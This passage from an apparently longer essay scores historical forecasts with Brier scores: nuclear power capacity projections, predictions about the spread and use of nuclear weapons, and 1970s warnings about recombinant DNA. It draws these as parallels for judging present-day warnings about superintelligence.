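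A careful forecaster could have allowed for this by calculating what would follow if growth halved, which didn't require foreseeing the oil crisis of 1973. By the time of the highest projections, the crisis had already happened and oil had quadrupled in price within three months. Goodman and Krymm wrote that the price rise made demand much harder to forecast, because economists had measured customers' responses only to small price changes. Even so, they said their estimate would hardly change if fossil fuel prices fell by a third.

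The nuclear share fell short mainly because reactors became more expensive to build. The AEC's studies of plants started in 1967, 1971 and 1973 showed construction costs tripling, for coal plants as well as nuclear ones. Anyone making a forecast in late 1974 could have used that trend. Planners in 1955 had no such data, but they knew they were estimating the cost of an industry from a few prototypes. A similar percentage rise hurt nuclear power more than coal because reactors were already more expensive to build. The European planners of 1967 expected a reactor to cost $150 per kilowatt and a conventional plant $125. If both tripled, the gap that cheap fuel had to make up would grow from $25 to $75 per kilowatt.

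Longer construction times and higher interest rates also raised the cost of nuclear plants. In the United States, a project started in 1967 took about five years, and planners expected one started in mid-1974 to take nine. A company borrows throughout construction and earns nothing from the plant until it opens. If it spends evenly over five years and pays 6% interest, interest adds about 17% to the cost by the time the plant opens. Over nine years at 10%, interest adds about 62%. A forecaster in 1965 could hardly have predicted the interest rates of 1980, but could have worked out how sensitive nuclear power was to interest rates, because the Cowles economists had already shown that capital was a large part of its cost.

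Regulation and public opposition were the hardest causes to quantify. Goodman and Krymm named both, along with financing, and said that nobody could yet quantify several of these constraints. American reactor orders had already collapsed before the accident at Three Mile Island, Pennsylvania, in March 1979, so that accident, whose date nobody could have predicted, cannot explain why the 1974 projections failed. Orders peaked in 1973, and in 1975 and 1976 utilities cancelled nine more reactors than they ordered.

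### Ranges that were too narrow

Several of these forecasts count as hedged because they gave a range. Goodman and Krymm wrote that caution required a minimum and a maximum. But the ranges were too narrow. The top of the AEC's world range was only 1.6 times the bottom, and the actual figure was a seventh of the bottom. If "minimum" and "maximum" meant that the forecasters were 90% sure the actual figure would fall between them, the Brier score is 0.81, as bad as for a confident forecast that turned out wrong.

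Retrospective comparisons of electricity forecasts show the same thing. Global Chance, a French association of energy analysts, set French official forecasts of electricity use beside the outcomes. Four of those forecasts were ranges, and all four were too high:

| Year of French forecast | Year predicted | Range (terawatt-hours) | Actual |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1974 | 1985 | 355 to 420 | 303 |
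| 1978 | 1990 | 350 to 450 | 349 |
| 1979 | 1990 | 400 to 450 | 349 |
| 1979 | 2000 | 530 to 700 | 430 |

The 1978 range missed only narrowly. The same slowdown in demand also caused all four misses, so they are weaker evidence than four independent misses would be. But the forecasters seem to have treated the slowdown only as a reason to lower the range slightly, when it was also a reason to widen it.

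Revisions of nuclear forecasts followed a similar course. In 1975 the US government cut the AEC's lowest forecast of US capacity in 2000 from 850 to 625 GW, according to ORNL, the federal laboratory at Oak Ridge in Tennessee. By early 1979 it expected 340 GW. That year the GAO, the auditing arm of Congress, also considered a severe case in which the government issued no more construction permits and utilities finished every plant that already had one. Capacity would then peak at 152 GW. This was still about 50% higher than the actual figure for 2000, because utilities abandoned many plants for which they held permits. In 1980 the IAEA lowered its world forecast to between 1,030 and 1,650 GW, and a chart in IAEA (1989) shows its low estimates falling repeatedly through the 1980s.

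A better guide to the right width was available at the time. Goodman and Krymm printed the successive forecasts of American capacity in 1980. They rose from 40 GW in the 1962 forecast to 151 GW in the 1971 one, then fell to 102 GW in 1974. If expert opinion about a date less than twenty years away could almost quadruple in nine years, a range for 2000 whose top was 1.6 times its bottom was far too narrow. (The United States had about 52 GW at the end of 1980, so the oldest forecast was the closest.)

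Later forecasts have not always been too optimistic. The International Energy Agency's 2000 outlook had world capacity falling to 323 GW by 2020, according to the World Nuclear Association's *IEA Scenarios and the Outlook for Nuclear Power*. The actual figure was about 390 GW. But the IAEA's low projection of 2007 may prove too high. It gave 447 GW for 2030, counting only reactors that were running, under construction or firmly planned. Foro Nuclear's *IAEA increases its nuclear growth projections* reports that the world had 377 GW running and about 64 GW under construction at the end of 2024. Even if all of those new reactors open by 2030 and no old one closes, the total will be 441 GW, unless some of the reactors now suspended restart.

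### Were they goals, or did policy defeat them?

Some of the numbers can be defended because the forecasters were setting goals or promoting an industry. In *A target for Euratom*, three senior officials proposed that the European Community build 15 GW of nuclear capacity by 1967 (Armand, Etzel and Giordani, 1957). As the title indicates, this was a target. The Community had about 2 GW in 1967. The IAEA's 5,300 GW is also partly defensible, because Goodman and Krymm called it hypothetical and said that it assumed the removal of every constraint specific to nuclear power within ten years. It was therefore a forecast conditional on something that never happened.

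The defence doesn't apply to the 3,600 GW figure. Goodman and Krymm labelled it "most likely", kept it separate from the hypothetical case, and used it to calculate how much uranium the world would have to mine. Agencies also mixed goals with forecasts. In the mid-1960s, Euratom described its target of 40 GW by 1980 as a minimum that the Community would probably exceed. Readers at the time couldn't tell how much of such a number reflected advocacy. They could only have noticed that the agencies publishing the highest figures also promoted the technology.

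France is the best test of the other defence, that the technology worked and politicians got in its way. The French government backed reactors throughout and, as Global Chance notes, the national electricity company did not abandon a single order. Yet the French forecast of 1973 put electricity use in 2000 at 750 terawatt-hours. Actual use was 430, and France ended up with more reactors than it needed.

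France also provides a rough upper limit for the world. In 2000 it got 76% of its electricity from reactors, the highest share of any country. If every country had matched that, with each reactor producing as much as it actually did, the world would have needed about 1,700 GW. That is nearly five times what it had, so policy could have made a large difference. But it is less than half the IAEA's most likely figure and below the bottom of the AEC's range.

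The effects of policy and technology on costs are also hard to separate. Safety rules made reactors slower and more expensive to build, and some of those rules may have been excessive. But coal plants tripled in cost over the same years, so nuclear regulation can't have been the only cause. The forecasters also hadn't made their predictions of how many reactors would exist conditional on support from governments and voters. The IAEA later acknowledged that its projections depend on political decisions that dozens of countries have not yet made, and said this was why it published a high and a low case.

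## Whether nuclear weapons would spread and be used

While energy agencies were overestimating how many reactors the world would build, other people were making predictions about nuclear weapons. Many of them expected an unprecedented catastrophe, which makes their forecasts the closest historical parallel to warnings about superintelligence. They had an advantage over people warning about superintelligence, because after August 1945 everyone knew that the weapon worked and what it did to a city. They still had to predict how many governments would build it and whether any would use it again.

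### The people who expected war

Some early warnings had no date. Albert Einstein said in September 1945 that only a world government could save civilisation, and nobody can mark that wrong because the disaster might still come. Bertrand Russell set a deadline in his 1950 essay "The Future of Mankind". He predicted that by the end of the century, barring something "quite unforeseeable", human life would have ended, the survivors of a catastrophe would have gone back to barbarism, or a single government would hold all the major weapons. None of the three happened. If the exception lowers his claim to 90%, its Brier score is 0.81, worse than the 0.25 for a forecast of 50%.

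C. P. Snow, a British novelist who had trained as a scientist, was surer still. In an address to American scientists in December 1960, printed in *Science* the next month, he said governments could accept limits on nuclear arms, starting with an agreement to stop tests, though he admitted this was risky. If they carried on without an agreement, he said, China and several other states would have a stock of bombs within six years, and "within, at the most, ten years, some of those bombs are going off". He called this a certainty. People who cite the forecast often drop the condition. In the preface to *Atomic Obsession*, the political scientist John Mueller (2009) recalls only a "distinguished pundit" who was certain that several weapons would go off within ten years.

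Snow argued statistically that if enough states make enough bombs, accident, folly or madness will eventually set some off. The same is true of any steady risk, however small, so this reasoning alone can't be used to predict when an explosion will happen. A 99% chance of an explosion within ten years requires a risk of about 37% each year, and Snow gave no estimate of the yearly risk.

Other people who worked on the problem were more guarded. Snow was a visiting lecturer in a programme on arms control at Caltech in 1960–61, as were the strategists Herman Kahn and Thomas Schelling. Engineering and Science's summary of the programme, *Scorpions in a Bottle* (1961), lists ways a nuclear war might start, including a false alarm, a third country provoking the two big powers, and a small war that grows. It concludes that "none of these possibilities can be ruled out" and puts no date or probability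 on any of them. The chemist Linus Pauling, another of the lecturers, warned in *Summary of Convocation Address, University of Missouri* (1962) that all culture "may be destroyed" unless people tackled the problem rationally.

Leo Szilard had hedged about the chain reaction in 1939 but hedged little in 1962, when he wrote that he believed the United States was heading for all-out war and that the chances of getting through the next ten years without one were "slim". According to *Living with the Bomb*, a 1955 New Zealand article, Winston Churchill thought a major war "most unlikely" for three or four years, because until then only the United States could deliver a full-scale hydrogen bomb attack at short notice.

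Many later warnings were too vague to score. Humphry (1982) quotes Lord Mountbatten, a former chief of Britain's armed forces, saying in 1979 that the world stood "on the brink of the final abyss". That phrase gives no date by which a war would have to happen, so the lack of one so far doesn't show that he was wrong.

### How many countries would have the bomb

On 21 March 1963 a reporter asked President John F. Kennedy whether he still hoped for a treaty banning nuclear tests. Kennedy answered that he was "haunted by the feeling" that, unless the negotiations succeeded, there might be 10 nuclear powers by 1970 instead of 4, and 15 or 20 by 1975 (*The President's News Conference*, 1963). He also saw "the possibility" of a president in the 1970s facing a world in which 15, 20 or 25 nations had the weapons. These numbers were totals, and Kennedy stated them as possibilities if the negotiations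 failed, but people often remember them as a flat prediction of 15 to 25 new nuclear states.

Kennedy's warning drew on an estimate from Defense Secretary Robert McNamara, who had told him a month earlier that at least eight more countries might have the bomb within ten years: China, Sweden, India, Australia, Japan, South Africa, West Germany and Israel. Ten years later, China had tested one and Israel almost certainly had some. India set off a nuclear explosion in 1974, and South Africa built six bombs and later dismantled them. The other four never built any.

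McNamara's memorandum was better than this count suggests, because it also rated how much each country wanted the bomb. *Predicting Proliferation* (Yusuf, 2009), a Brookings Institution survey of six decades of such forecasts, gives the ratings. China, rated "high", and Israel, rated "moderate to high", were the two countries that had the bomb within the decade. Egypt had the same rating as Israel but did not build one. West Germany was rated "moderate", and the rest were low or unclear. A reader of the memorandum could have identified the most likely countries, but Kennedy's public version gave only the totals.

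In August 1949, five days before the first Soviet nuclear test, a CIA report still gave mid-1953 as the most probable date. This should have been an easy forecast. As Asterisk's *How Long Until Armageddon?* points out, the forecasters had only one country and one technology to consider, and they already knew how the technology worked. China first tested a bomb in October 1964. A 1957 US estimate had implied a date after 1967, a 1960 estimate correctly gave 1962 to 1964, and a 1962 estimate moved the date later again. The analysts had also expected a plutonium bomb, but China used uranium.

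The estimates were often more accurate on whether a country would build a bomb at all. The 1960 estimate predicted that European countries able to build one would not do so as long as they trusted American promises to defend them. The 1966 estimate named India as the only country in a position to build nuclear weapons over the next several years, and India was the next to test one, though not until 1974.

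Independent experts were more pessimistic than the intelligence agencies. In 1966 the British writer Leonard Beaton suggested that there could be 32 nuclear states by 1995, although four years earlier he and John Maddox had argued that the right incentives would stop many countries from building bombs. Yusuf calls the figure "little more than conjecture". Yusuf found that every country that built the bomb had earlier appeared on at least one list of potential nuclear states, but that most countries on the lists never came close to building one. If every country that forecasters once ranked among the most likely to build the bomb had done so, the world would have had at least 19 nuclear powers.

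Yusuf attributes much of the error to forecasters who assumed that countries able to build a bomb intended to build one. The British politician Denis Healey wrote in 1960 that no country had yet resisted the temptation once it was able. His claim rested on four cases at most, and by Beaton and Maddox's reckoning it was already false, because Canada had been able to build a bomb since 1957 and had chosen not to. Neglecting motive may also explain why forecasters erred in both directions. The Soviet Union and China wanted the bomb badly and got it earlier than most estimates, while Sweden and Japan could have built one and didn't.

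Simply extrapolating from the past rate would have been more accurate than Kennedy's figures. Between 1945 and 1963, three countries joined the United States as nuclear powers, or one every six years. At that rate there would have been six nuclear powers by 1975, and there were six, or seven if India's single test counts.

### The outcome and the scores

Nine states now have nuclear weapons, according to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's statement *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026). They are the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France, China, India, Pakistan, North Korea and Israel, and together they had about 12,187 warheads in January 2026. Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since the bombing of Nagasaki on 9 August 1945. Accidents in Spain in 1966 and Greenland in 1968 set off the ordinary explosives in some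 American nuclear bombs but caused no nuclear explosion.

None of the events in the table below happened. The probabilities are readings of the forecasters' words, with "may" again at 37%.

| Forecast | Probability | Brier score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Snow, 1960: bombs go off within ten years if there is no arms agreement | 99% | 0.98 |
| Russell, 1950: extinction, barbarism or world government by 2000 | 90% | 0.81 |
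| Szilard, 1962: war within ten years | 80% to 90% | 0.64 to 0.81 |
| An agnostic, on any of these | 50% | 0.25 |
| Kennedy, 1963: at least 15 nuclear powers by 1975 if there is no test ban | 37% | 0.14 |
| Churchill, 1955: major war within three or four years | 10% to 20% | 0.01 to 0.04 |

Snow's score is close to the worst possible. Kennedy's is better than the agnostic's because he said only that his numbers might come true, though they were more than twice the actual ones. A reader who takes "haunted" to mean an even chance would give him 0.25.

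Strictly, neither man's condition was met, because in August 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. If that treaty counts as the agreement Snow and Kennedy wanted, their forecasts were never tested. But it let the signatories test underground and build as many bombs as they liked, France and China stayed out of it, and the superpowers did not limit their arsenals until 1972. Snow could still have been right only if this partial ban turned near-certain disaster within ten years into more than sixty years without a nuclear attack, which is hard to believe.

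Kenneth Waltz, an American political scientist, was about as confident in the opposite direction. He argued in 1981 that a slow spread of nuclear weapons was more to be welcomed than feared, because leaders who face nuclear retaliation become cautious. Yusuf reports that Waltz saw no danger of accidental or irrational nuclear catastrophe in new nuclear states. So far this forecast scores almost perfectly. Nuclear weapons have not stopped countries from fighting, however. India and Pakistan fought a limited war in 1999 and nearly fought another in 2001–02. In May 2025 India attacked Pakistani air and missile bases that, according to SIPRI, probably have nuclear roles, before both sides took steps to avoid escalation. Waltz's forecast also has no end date, so it can never be finally confirmed, though one nuclear war between such countries would refute it.

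The forecasts of nuclear war are all judged against the same decades without one, so together they count for little more than a single observation. The forecasts about spread are better evidence because dozens of countries made separate decisions about whether to build nuclear weapons.

### Did the warnings prevent what they predicted?

Some of these warnings may have failed to come true because they prompted people to prevent the disaster. The same question arises about the biologists who called for a pause in some recombinant DNA experiments in 1974. This defence of the nuclear warnings holds only if they changed policy and the policy stopped countries from building or using bombs.

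There is good evidence that fear of the bomb's spread changed policy. Kennedy said publicly at the time that it was why he persisted with the test ban talks. Yusuf is more tentative about the forecasters' influence, writing that the emphasis Kennedy and his successor Lyndon Johnson put on arms control "may well have been a consequence" of intelligence reports from the late 1950s. Alarming forecasts could also work against arms control. In 1950 a National Security Council paper, NSC-68, predicted that the Soviet Union would have as many as 200 nuclear weapons by mid-1954. This gross overestimate helped persuade President Truman to begin a large military build-up.

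It is harder to say how much the policies achieved. *Toward a More Proliferated World?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, credits treaties, American promises to defend allies, and penalties such as sanctions. The clearest examples are South Korea and Taiwan, which were working towards a bomb in the 1970s until the United States pressed them to stop. Mueller, however, thinks control measures made little difference. *Notes on ‘Atomic Obsession’ (2009)* offers the guess that he underrates them, but "not by a ton".

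The Non-Proliferation Treaty probably does not deserve most of the credit, because US intelligence had already dropped every developed country from its list of leading suspects in 1966, two years before countries began signing the treaty and four years before it took effect. American security guarantees are a more likely explanation, since they were in place by then and the 1960 estimate had predicted they would work. But the United States promised to defend Western Europe in April 1949, before any other country had the bomb, so that promise was hardly a response to forecasts of 20 nuclear powers.

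It is also easy to give prevention too much credit. According to Yusuf, most of the countries on the lists never started a weapons programme. Pelopidas (2011) argued that American experts and policymakers shared a "proliferation paradigm" that shaped how they saw both the nuclear past and future. Anyone who assumes that countries will build the bomb unless stopped will count each one that didn't as a policy success.

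The defence is therefore partly convincing for Kennedy, who warned about the spread of nuclear weapons and then acted on his warning. It is much weaker for Snow, because none of these policies removed the American and Soviet bombs, which were the great majority of those that could have gone off.

### What eighty quiet years can show

A long period without nuclear war is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. If the risk of nuclear war is p each year, and the years are independent, the chance of avoiding one for n years is (1 − p)ⁿ. With a 1% yearly risk, the chance of avoiding nuclear war for eighty years is 0.99⁸⁰, or about 45%. With a 5% yearly risk, it is under 2%.

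| Yearly risk of nuclear war | Chance of 10 quiet years | Chance of 80 quiet years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1% | 99% | 92% |
| 1% | 90% | 45% |
| 2% | 82% | 20% |
| 5% | 60% | 1.7% |
| 10% | 35% | 0.02% |
| 37% (Snow's forecast) | 1% | practically none |

Eighty years without a nuclear war are strong evidence against the higher estimates of the yearly risk. Suppose someone in 1945 thought that yearly risks of 5% and 1% were equally plausible. The chance of eighty years without a war is 45% if the yearly risk is 1% and 1.7% if it is 5%, so this person should now favour the 1% estimate by about 27 to 1. But someone who was undecided between 1% and 0.1% should favour the lower figure by only about 2 to 1. Over a century, a 1% yearly risk gives a 63% chance of nuclear war, while a 0.1% risk gives a chance below 10%.

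Scoring rules have the same problem. A forecaster who gave a 10% chance of nuclear war in each of the eight decades would have a Brier score of 0.01, compared with a perfect score of zero for one who called it impossible every time. A single war would more than reverse that tiny gap. So the evidence shows that Snow was far too confident, but it can't show that people who worried about a 1% yearly risk were wrong.

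The real risk has also varied from year to year. Theodore Sorensen, Kennedy's adviser, later reported that the president had put the odds of war during the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 at between one in three and even. Kennedy may have been wrong, but if the odds were one in three, those two weeks carried more risk than forty years at 1% a year. Accounts of near misses can therefore provide evidence of danger that a count of years without nuclear war leaves out.

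### Wars that would leave nobody to keep score

Anyone comparing forecasts with outcomes will find that humanity has survived so far, however large the danger was, because a nuclear war that killed everyone would have left nobody to make the comparison. This biases the evidence towards failed warnings. Survival so far is almost no evidence for or against a forecast that everyone will die, such as some people now make about AI.

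The selection effect is large only if nearly every nuclear war would have killed everyone. A 5% yearly risk of nuclear war gives a 1.7% chance of eighty years without one. Among histories with survivors, that chance rises to only 1.8% if one nuclear war in ten would have killed everyone, 3.3% if half would have, and 14% if nine in ten would have.

Few experts believe that. Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse*, an essay sceptical of doom forecasts, argues that people would rebuild after a nuclear war and dismisses the theory of nuclear winter, in which soot from burning cities blocks sunlight and ruins harvests. Scientists who defend the theory expect a far worse outcome. In 2022 Lili Xia and colleagues estimated in *Nature Food* that famine after a war between the United States and Russia could kill more than five billion people. That would still leave close to three billion alive,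 and a war between smaller nuclear powers would leave more.

The argument doesn't help Snow, because he predicted only that some bombs would go off, and if a few had exploded in the 1960s, many people would have survived to confirm it. An earlier forecast of catastrophe was tested directly. In 1932 the British politician Stanley Baldwin told Parliament that bombing from the air would wipe out European civilisation in the next war, adding "as it will be". The war began seven years later and killed about 7% of Europe's people, by Palladium's estimate, but European civilisation survived.

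## Whether recombinant DNA would be dangerous or useful

The biologists who worried about recombinant DNA in the 1970s could run small experiments, look for harm and revise their estimates within a few years, whereas people who predicted a nuclear war could only wait to see whether one came. The biologists also predicted benefits, often in the same documents as the dangers, so we can check both against what happened.

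### Why Paul Berg's experiment alarmed his colleagues

Bacteria carry small rings of DNA called plasmids, which they copy and pass on when they divide. To make recombinant DNA, a researcher cuts a plasmid open with a restriction enzyme, a protein that cuts DNA at a particular sequence. In 1972 a student in Herbert Boyer's laboratory in San Francisco isolated an enzyme called EcoRI, which leaves "sticky" ends that attach to any other DNA cut by the same enzyme. A piece of frog DNA cut with EcoRI will therefore attach to a plasmid cut with EcoRI and close the ring. The researcher puts the ring into a bacterium, which copies the frog DNA along with its own. *Asilomar Conference on Laboratory Precautions When Conducting Recombinant DNA Research* (Peterson, 2010) reports that Boyer, Stanley Cohen and John Morrow had done this by mid-1973.

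Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, had planned a more worrying combination in 1971. He wanted to use a monkey virus called SV40 to carry genes into animal cells, and his student Janet Mertz wanted to know whether bacteria would copy the virus's DNA. SV40 causes tumours in hamsters and makes human cells in a dish look like tumour cells. They planned to use the bacterium *Escherichia coli* (*E. coli*), a species that lives in the human gut.

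Mertz described the plan on a course at Cold Spring Harbor, New York, and her instructor, Robert Pollack, telephoned Berg to object. Donald Fredrickson, who directed the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) during the controversy, recounts this in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (1991) and quotes Pollack calling the situation a "pre-Hiroshima condition". Pollack meant that it would be a disaster if one of the agents in laboratories turned out to cause cancer in people, but he didn't say how likely that was. Berg postponed that part of the work in the autumn.

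Several million people had already received early polio vaccine that contained the virus SV40, because manufacturers had grown the vaccine in monkey kidney cells. Experts who reviewed the records in January 1973 found no sign that SV40 had changed cancer rates, though a firm answer needed a larger study.

### From the Gordon Conference to the federal guidelines

In June 1973 Boyer told the Gordon Conference on Nucleic Acids, an informal research meeting, what EcoRI could do. The participants voted to alert the National Academy of Sciences, and the meeting's chairs, Maxine Singer and Dieter Söll, wrote to warn it of hybrids "with biological activity of unpredictable nature". The Academy asked Berg to form a committee. In July 1974 Berg, Baltimore and nine others, including Boyer, Cohen and James Watson, the co-discoverer of DNA's structure, published a letter asking scientists everywhere to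 put off two types of experiment. One type would give bacteria new genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance, and the other would join DNA from animal viruses to plasmids or other viral DNA. Scientists universally observed the moratorium.

About 150 biologists met at Asilomar, California, in February 1975 and agreed that most recombinant DNA research should resume under safeguards. The NIH issued guidelines in July 1976. According to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, they required both physical and biological containment. Physical containment ranged from ordinary good practice (P1) to airlocks and showers (P4). Biological containment meant using bacteria so weakened that, for the riskier experiments, only about one in 100 million should survive outside the laboratory. The guidelines also banned a few experiments,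 such as those using DNA from the most dangerous germs. The NIH first relaxed the rules substantially at the end of 1978.

### How sure the alarmed scientists were

Erwin Chargaff, a retired Columbia biochemist, called genetic engineering "an irreversible attack on the biosphere", a phrase quoted secondhand in Khan's *then your eyes shall be opened, and ye shall be as gods* (2008). In April 1977, Time's *Doomsday* quoted him asking whether anyone had the right to counteract, irreversibly, "the evolutionary wisdom of millions of years". Chargaff sounds certain, but his forecasts are too vague to score, because he named no harm that anyone could look for and an irreversible change need not be harmful.

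Robert Sinsheimer, the chairman of biology at Caltech, made a more specific prediction. Bacteria have no cell nucleus, while plants and animals do, and the two groups switch their genes on and off in different ways. *Promise and Hazards of Recombinant DNA Research* (1976), a report from the Federation of American Scientists, quotes Sinsheimer as writing that putting the control signals of higher organisms into bacteria on an appreciable scale "cannot but significantly perturb" the relations between the two groups. That wording is close to certainty, but he used "one can imagine" to introduce his suggestion that viruses of bacteria might gain the power to infect animal cells. Laboratories have since put most of the human genome into *E. coli* in pieces, including control signals, and nobody has reported the disturbance he predicted. If we read him as 95% sure, his Brier score is 0.90, although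 "significantly" leaves room for argument.

The Harvard biologist George Wald (1976), in *Should Recombinant DNA Work End?*, told a public debate that there was "no quarrel about whether there are hazards". In the same speech he spoke of "our state of almost complete ignorance". The two statements are compatible if a hazard is something that might cause harm. But then Wald was predicting very little, and what he wanted was a change of place: he thought the work belonged in a few national or regional laboratories, away from cities and universities. (His own building at Harvard had an ineradicable infestation of ants, which he thought made it the last place to begin.)

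Liebe Cavalieri, a researcher at the Sloan-Kettering Institute, wrote "New strains of life – or death" for the *New York Times Magazine* in August 1976. The headline is alarming, but it names both outcomes and gives no odds.

Twenty years after Asilomar, Berg and Singer (1995) recalled in *The recombinant DNA controversy* that some scientists and officials had been "certain that recombinant DNA research was flirting with disaster". Some people probably were, but most of the critics still remembered by name were less certain. Kennedy's warning about 15 or 20 nuclear powers was likewise more careful than the version people remember.

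### The people who said nobody knew

Berg, Singer and David Baltimore, who helped organise Asilomar, argued that the risk was unknown and that work should continue under containment. The NIH guidelines adopted the same position. Wald quoted the guidelines' statement that the hazards could be "guessed at, speculated about, or voted on" but not known without experiments. At Asilomar, the British biologist Sydney Brenner challenged the audience by asking whether anyone believed the work could be done "with absolutely no hazard".

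This sounds agnostic, but Berg's own estimate of the risk was apparently much lower than 50%. *The Asilomar Conference* (Grace 2015), a study written for people preparing for the risks of AI, quotes an interview in which Berg told Grace that members of his committee thought the experiments "probably had little or no risk", but that nobody could say zero. He said this forty years later, when he knew the answer, so it deserves limited weight. But it fits the policy he supported in 1975, since someone who believed there was a 50% chance of an epidemic would hardly have let the work resume.

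The Asilomar statement also reflected concerns about liability and regulation, not only an estimate of risk. On the last evening, lawyers told the scientists that they could be liable if anything went wrong, which Berg thought changed the outcome "quite dramatically". Many participants expected the government to regulate them if they didn't regulate themselves. One critic quoted in Time said it was probably the first time that "the incendiaries formed their own fire brigade", and others saw a conflict of interest in scientists setting the rules for their own research.

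### Davis's argument from natural selection

Bernard Davis, who studied bacteria at Harvard Medical School, made the fullest case that the danger was tiny. He set it out in a letter to Berg in September 1974, five months before Asilomar. Grace reproduces a reconstruction of it by the historian Sheldon Krimsky:

1. Bacteria pick up foreign DNA in nature all the time, including in the human gut.
2. A new combination spreads only if it helps the bacterium to outcompete others.
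3. If the combinations that laboratories make had this advantage, they would already be common.
4. They will therefore die out, and the only people at risk are laboratory workers, who might catch an infection.

In January 1977 Davis presented the evidence in more detail in a public lecture. *Darwin, Pasteur and the Andromeda Strain*, the condensed version in The Harvard Crimson, considers separately the chances that an experiment makes a dangerous organism, that the organism infects a worker, and that it spreads.

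Davis pointed out that cells lining the gut constantly die and release their DNA among the bacteria there. Bacteria rarely absorb it, but the human species produces at least 10²⁰ gut bacteria every day, so combinations of human and bacterial DNA must have formed countless times. If bacteria carrying these combinations thrived, biologists would find stretches of mammalian DNA in *E. coli*, and they did not. He called the chance that a random fragment of animal DNA would carry a toxin gene or a tumour virus "exceedingly low, though not zero".

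Davis had more direct evidence on infection. The strain of *E. coli* in use, K-12, had lived in laboratories for decades. When researchers in England fed people a far larger dose than an accident would deliver, it disappeared from their stools within days. As evidence on spread, Davis used the records of Fort Detrick, the US Army's biological weapons laboratory in Maryland. Over 25 years of research on some of the most contagious germs known, workers there had suffered 423 infections, but nobody outside the laboratory had caught one from them.

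Wald had cited the same 423 infections, and three deaths, to show that containment fails. Both men were right, since the records show that workers in good laboratories still get infected but rarely spread the infection. Davis's reading mattered more for the public, which feared an epidemic, but was less reassuring for the workers.

Davis had evidence about infection and spread, but his claim about what nature had already tried was an inference, and it had a gap. A gene for antibiotic resistance usually burdens a bacterium, but it gives the bacterium a decisive advantage in a patient taking that antibiotic. Antibiotic resistance was one of the cases that had led Berg's committee to call for the moratorium. Stanley Falkow, a specialist in gut bacteria, also reported that a plasmid could have a "profound effect" on how well K-12 survived.

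An anonymous laboratory group made a second case for safety in the FAS report. It wrote that a toxic bacterium could arise by accident only if a fragment contained a toxin gene, the bacterium read the gene correctly, and enough of the poison escaped without first killing the bacterium. The group multiplied these small chances and called the likelihood "negligible". Errors in the estimates also multiply in such a calculation. Four independent steps with a chance of 1 in 100 each give 1 in 100 million, but if each chance is really 1 in 10, the answer is 1 in 10,000. One referee thought that a step the group considered rare, the transfer of DNA from bacteria to human cells, could easily happen when *Salmonella* invades a cell and dies there.

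The best-known scientists who played down the risk gave fewer reasons. Watson signed the 1974 letter, but at Asilomar he called for an end to the moratorium, and Singer asked what had changed in six months. He later dismissed the whole episode as "a silly emotional response", according to *Distillations*. He cited no new data in either remark. Not all the "no" votes at Asilomar were forecasts that the risk was negligible. Joshua Lederberg, another Nobel laureate, voted against the statement because he feared that its recommendations would become rigid law. He accepted containment for hazards that scientists could reasonably predict and objected to strict rules for implausible ones. Cohen voted no because the organisers wanted approval for a text he had not seen. In *The Manipulation of Genes* (1975), he wrote that natural barriers normally stop unrelated organisms from exchanging genes, which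 contradicts the first step of Davis's argument.

### How the experiments settled it

By the end of 1977 scientists had completed more than 250 investigations with recombinant DNA and seen no harm. This alone was weak evidence, because even if each investigation had carried a 1.2% chance of harm, there would still have been a 5% chance of seeing none in 250. Experts changed their minds mostly because of evidence about the E. coli strain K-12. Specialists who met at Falmouth, Massachusetts, in 1977 concluded that there was no serious risk of turning it into an epidemic germ. Some of the people who had called for the moratorium were soon drafting a statement that their earlier fears had been exaggerated.

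The most direct test used polyoma, a virus that infects mice very easily. Wallace Rowe and Malcolm Martin of the NIH and their colleagues published the results in 1979. They spliced the virus's entire genome into plasmids, put these into weakened *E. coli*, and fed or injected the bacteria into mice inside a maximum-containment laboratory. Antibodies to polyoma in a mouse's blood would show that the virus had escaped from the bacteria and infected the mouse. Bacteria carrying one copy of the genome infected no mice, but some mice became infected when the researchers joined two copies end to end and injected the purified DNA. The experiment showed that *E. coli* was a very poor vehicle for a virus, but it tested only one virus and could not rule out every route of infection. Krimsky judged that the NIH-sponsored risk experiments left some core questions about new hazards open.

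Biologists also found that genes move between species in nature. In 1976 the FAS report still said that nature apparently did not exchange genes between bacteria and higher organisms. Berg later told Grace that biologists had since learned that living cells, including microbes, constantly absorb foreign DNA in the wild. This supported the first step of Davis's argument, which had been partly conjecture when he wrote to Berg.

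By 1995 the evidence from experience was much stronger. Berg and Singer cited "literally millions of experiments" without a documented hazard to public health, and wrote that the people who had seen no risk at all had been right. A million harmless experiments make an average risk above about 3 in a million per experiment unlikely, but they can't show that the risk is zero. The most dangerous experiments contributed little to that average, because the guidelines had banned them or confined them to special laboratories.

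Warnings about recombinant DNA are unlikely to have prevented harm from ordinary experiments, as people argue warnings did for nuclear weapons. The NIH relaxed its guidelines step by step, and by 1995 most experiments were unregulated and good high schools included them in their courses. If the rules had been preventing serious harm, some sign of it should have appeared as they were relaxed.

The table scores each view as a prediction of whether recombinant DNA research would accidentally cause documented harm to public health by 1995. The probabilities are inferred from the wording of each view, except for the estimate by an unnamed biochemist in the FAS report.

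| View | Probability of harm | Brier score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Certain of disaster, as Berg and Singer recall some people | 95% to 99% | 0.90 to 0.98 |
| Agnostic | 50% | 0.25 |
| Berg's committee, as Berg recalled it: "little or no risk", but not zero | 1% to 10% | 0.0001 to 0.01 |
| Davis | 1% or less | 0.0001 or less |
| Unnamed biochemist: "extremely remote" | 1 in 100 million | practically 0 |

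The confident reassurers did best, and a 50–50 forecast did far worse than both them and Berg. But Berg and Davis differ by at most about 0.01, so the outcome is weak evidence about which of them had judged the risk better. The biochemist's figure is also less precise than it looks, because it is unclear from the quoted remark whether it is the chance per experiment, per year or for the whole field.

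### Whether the fears were reasonable at the time

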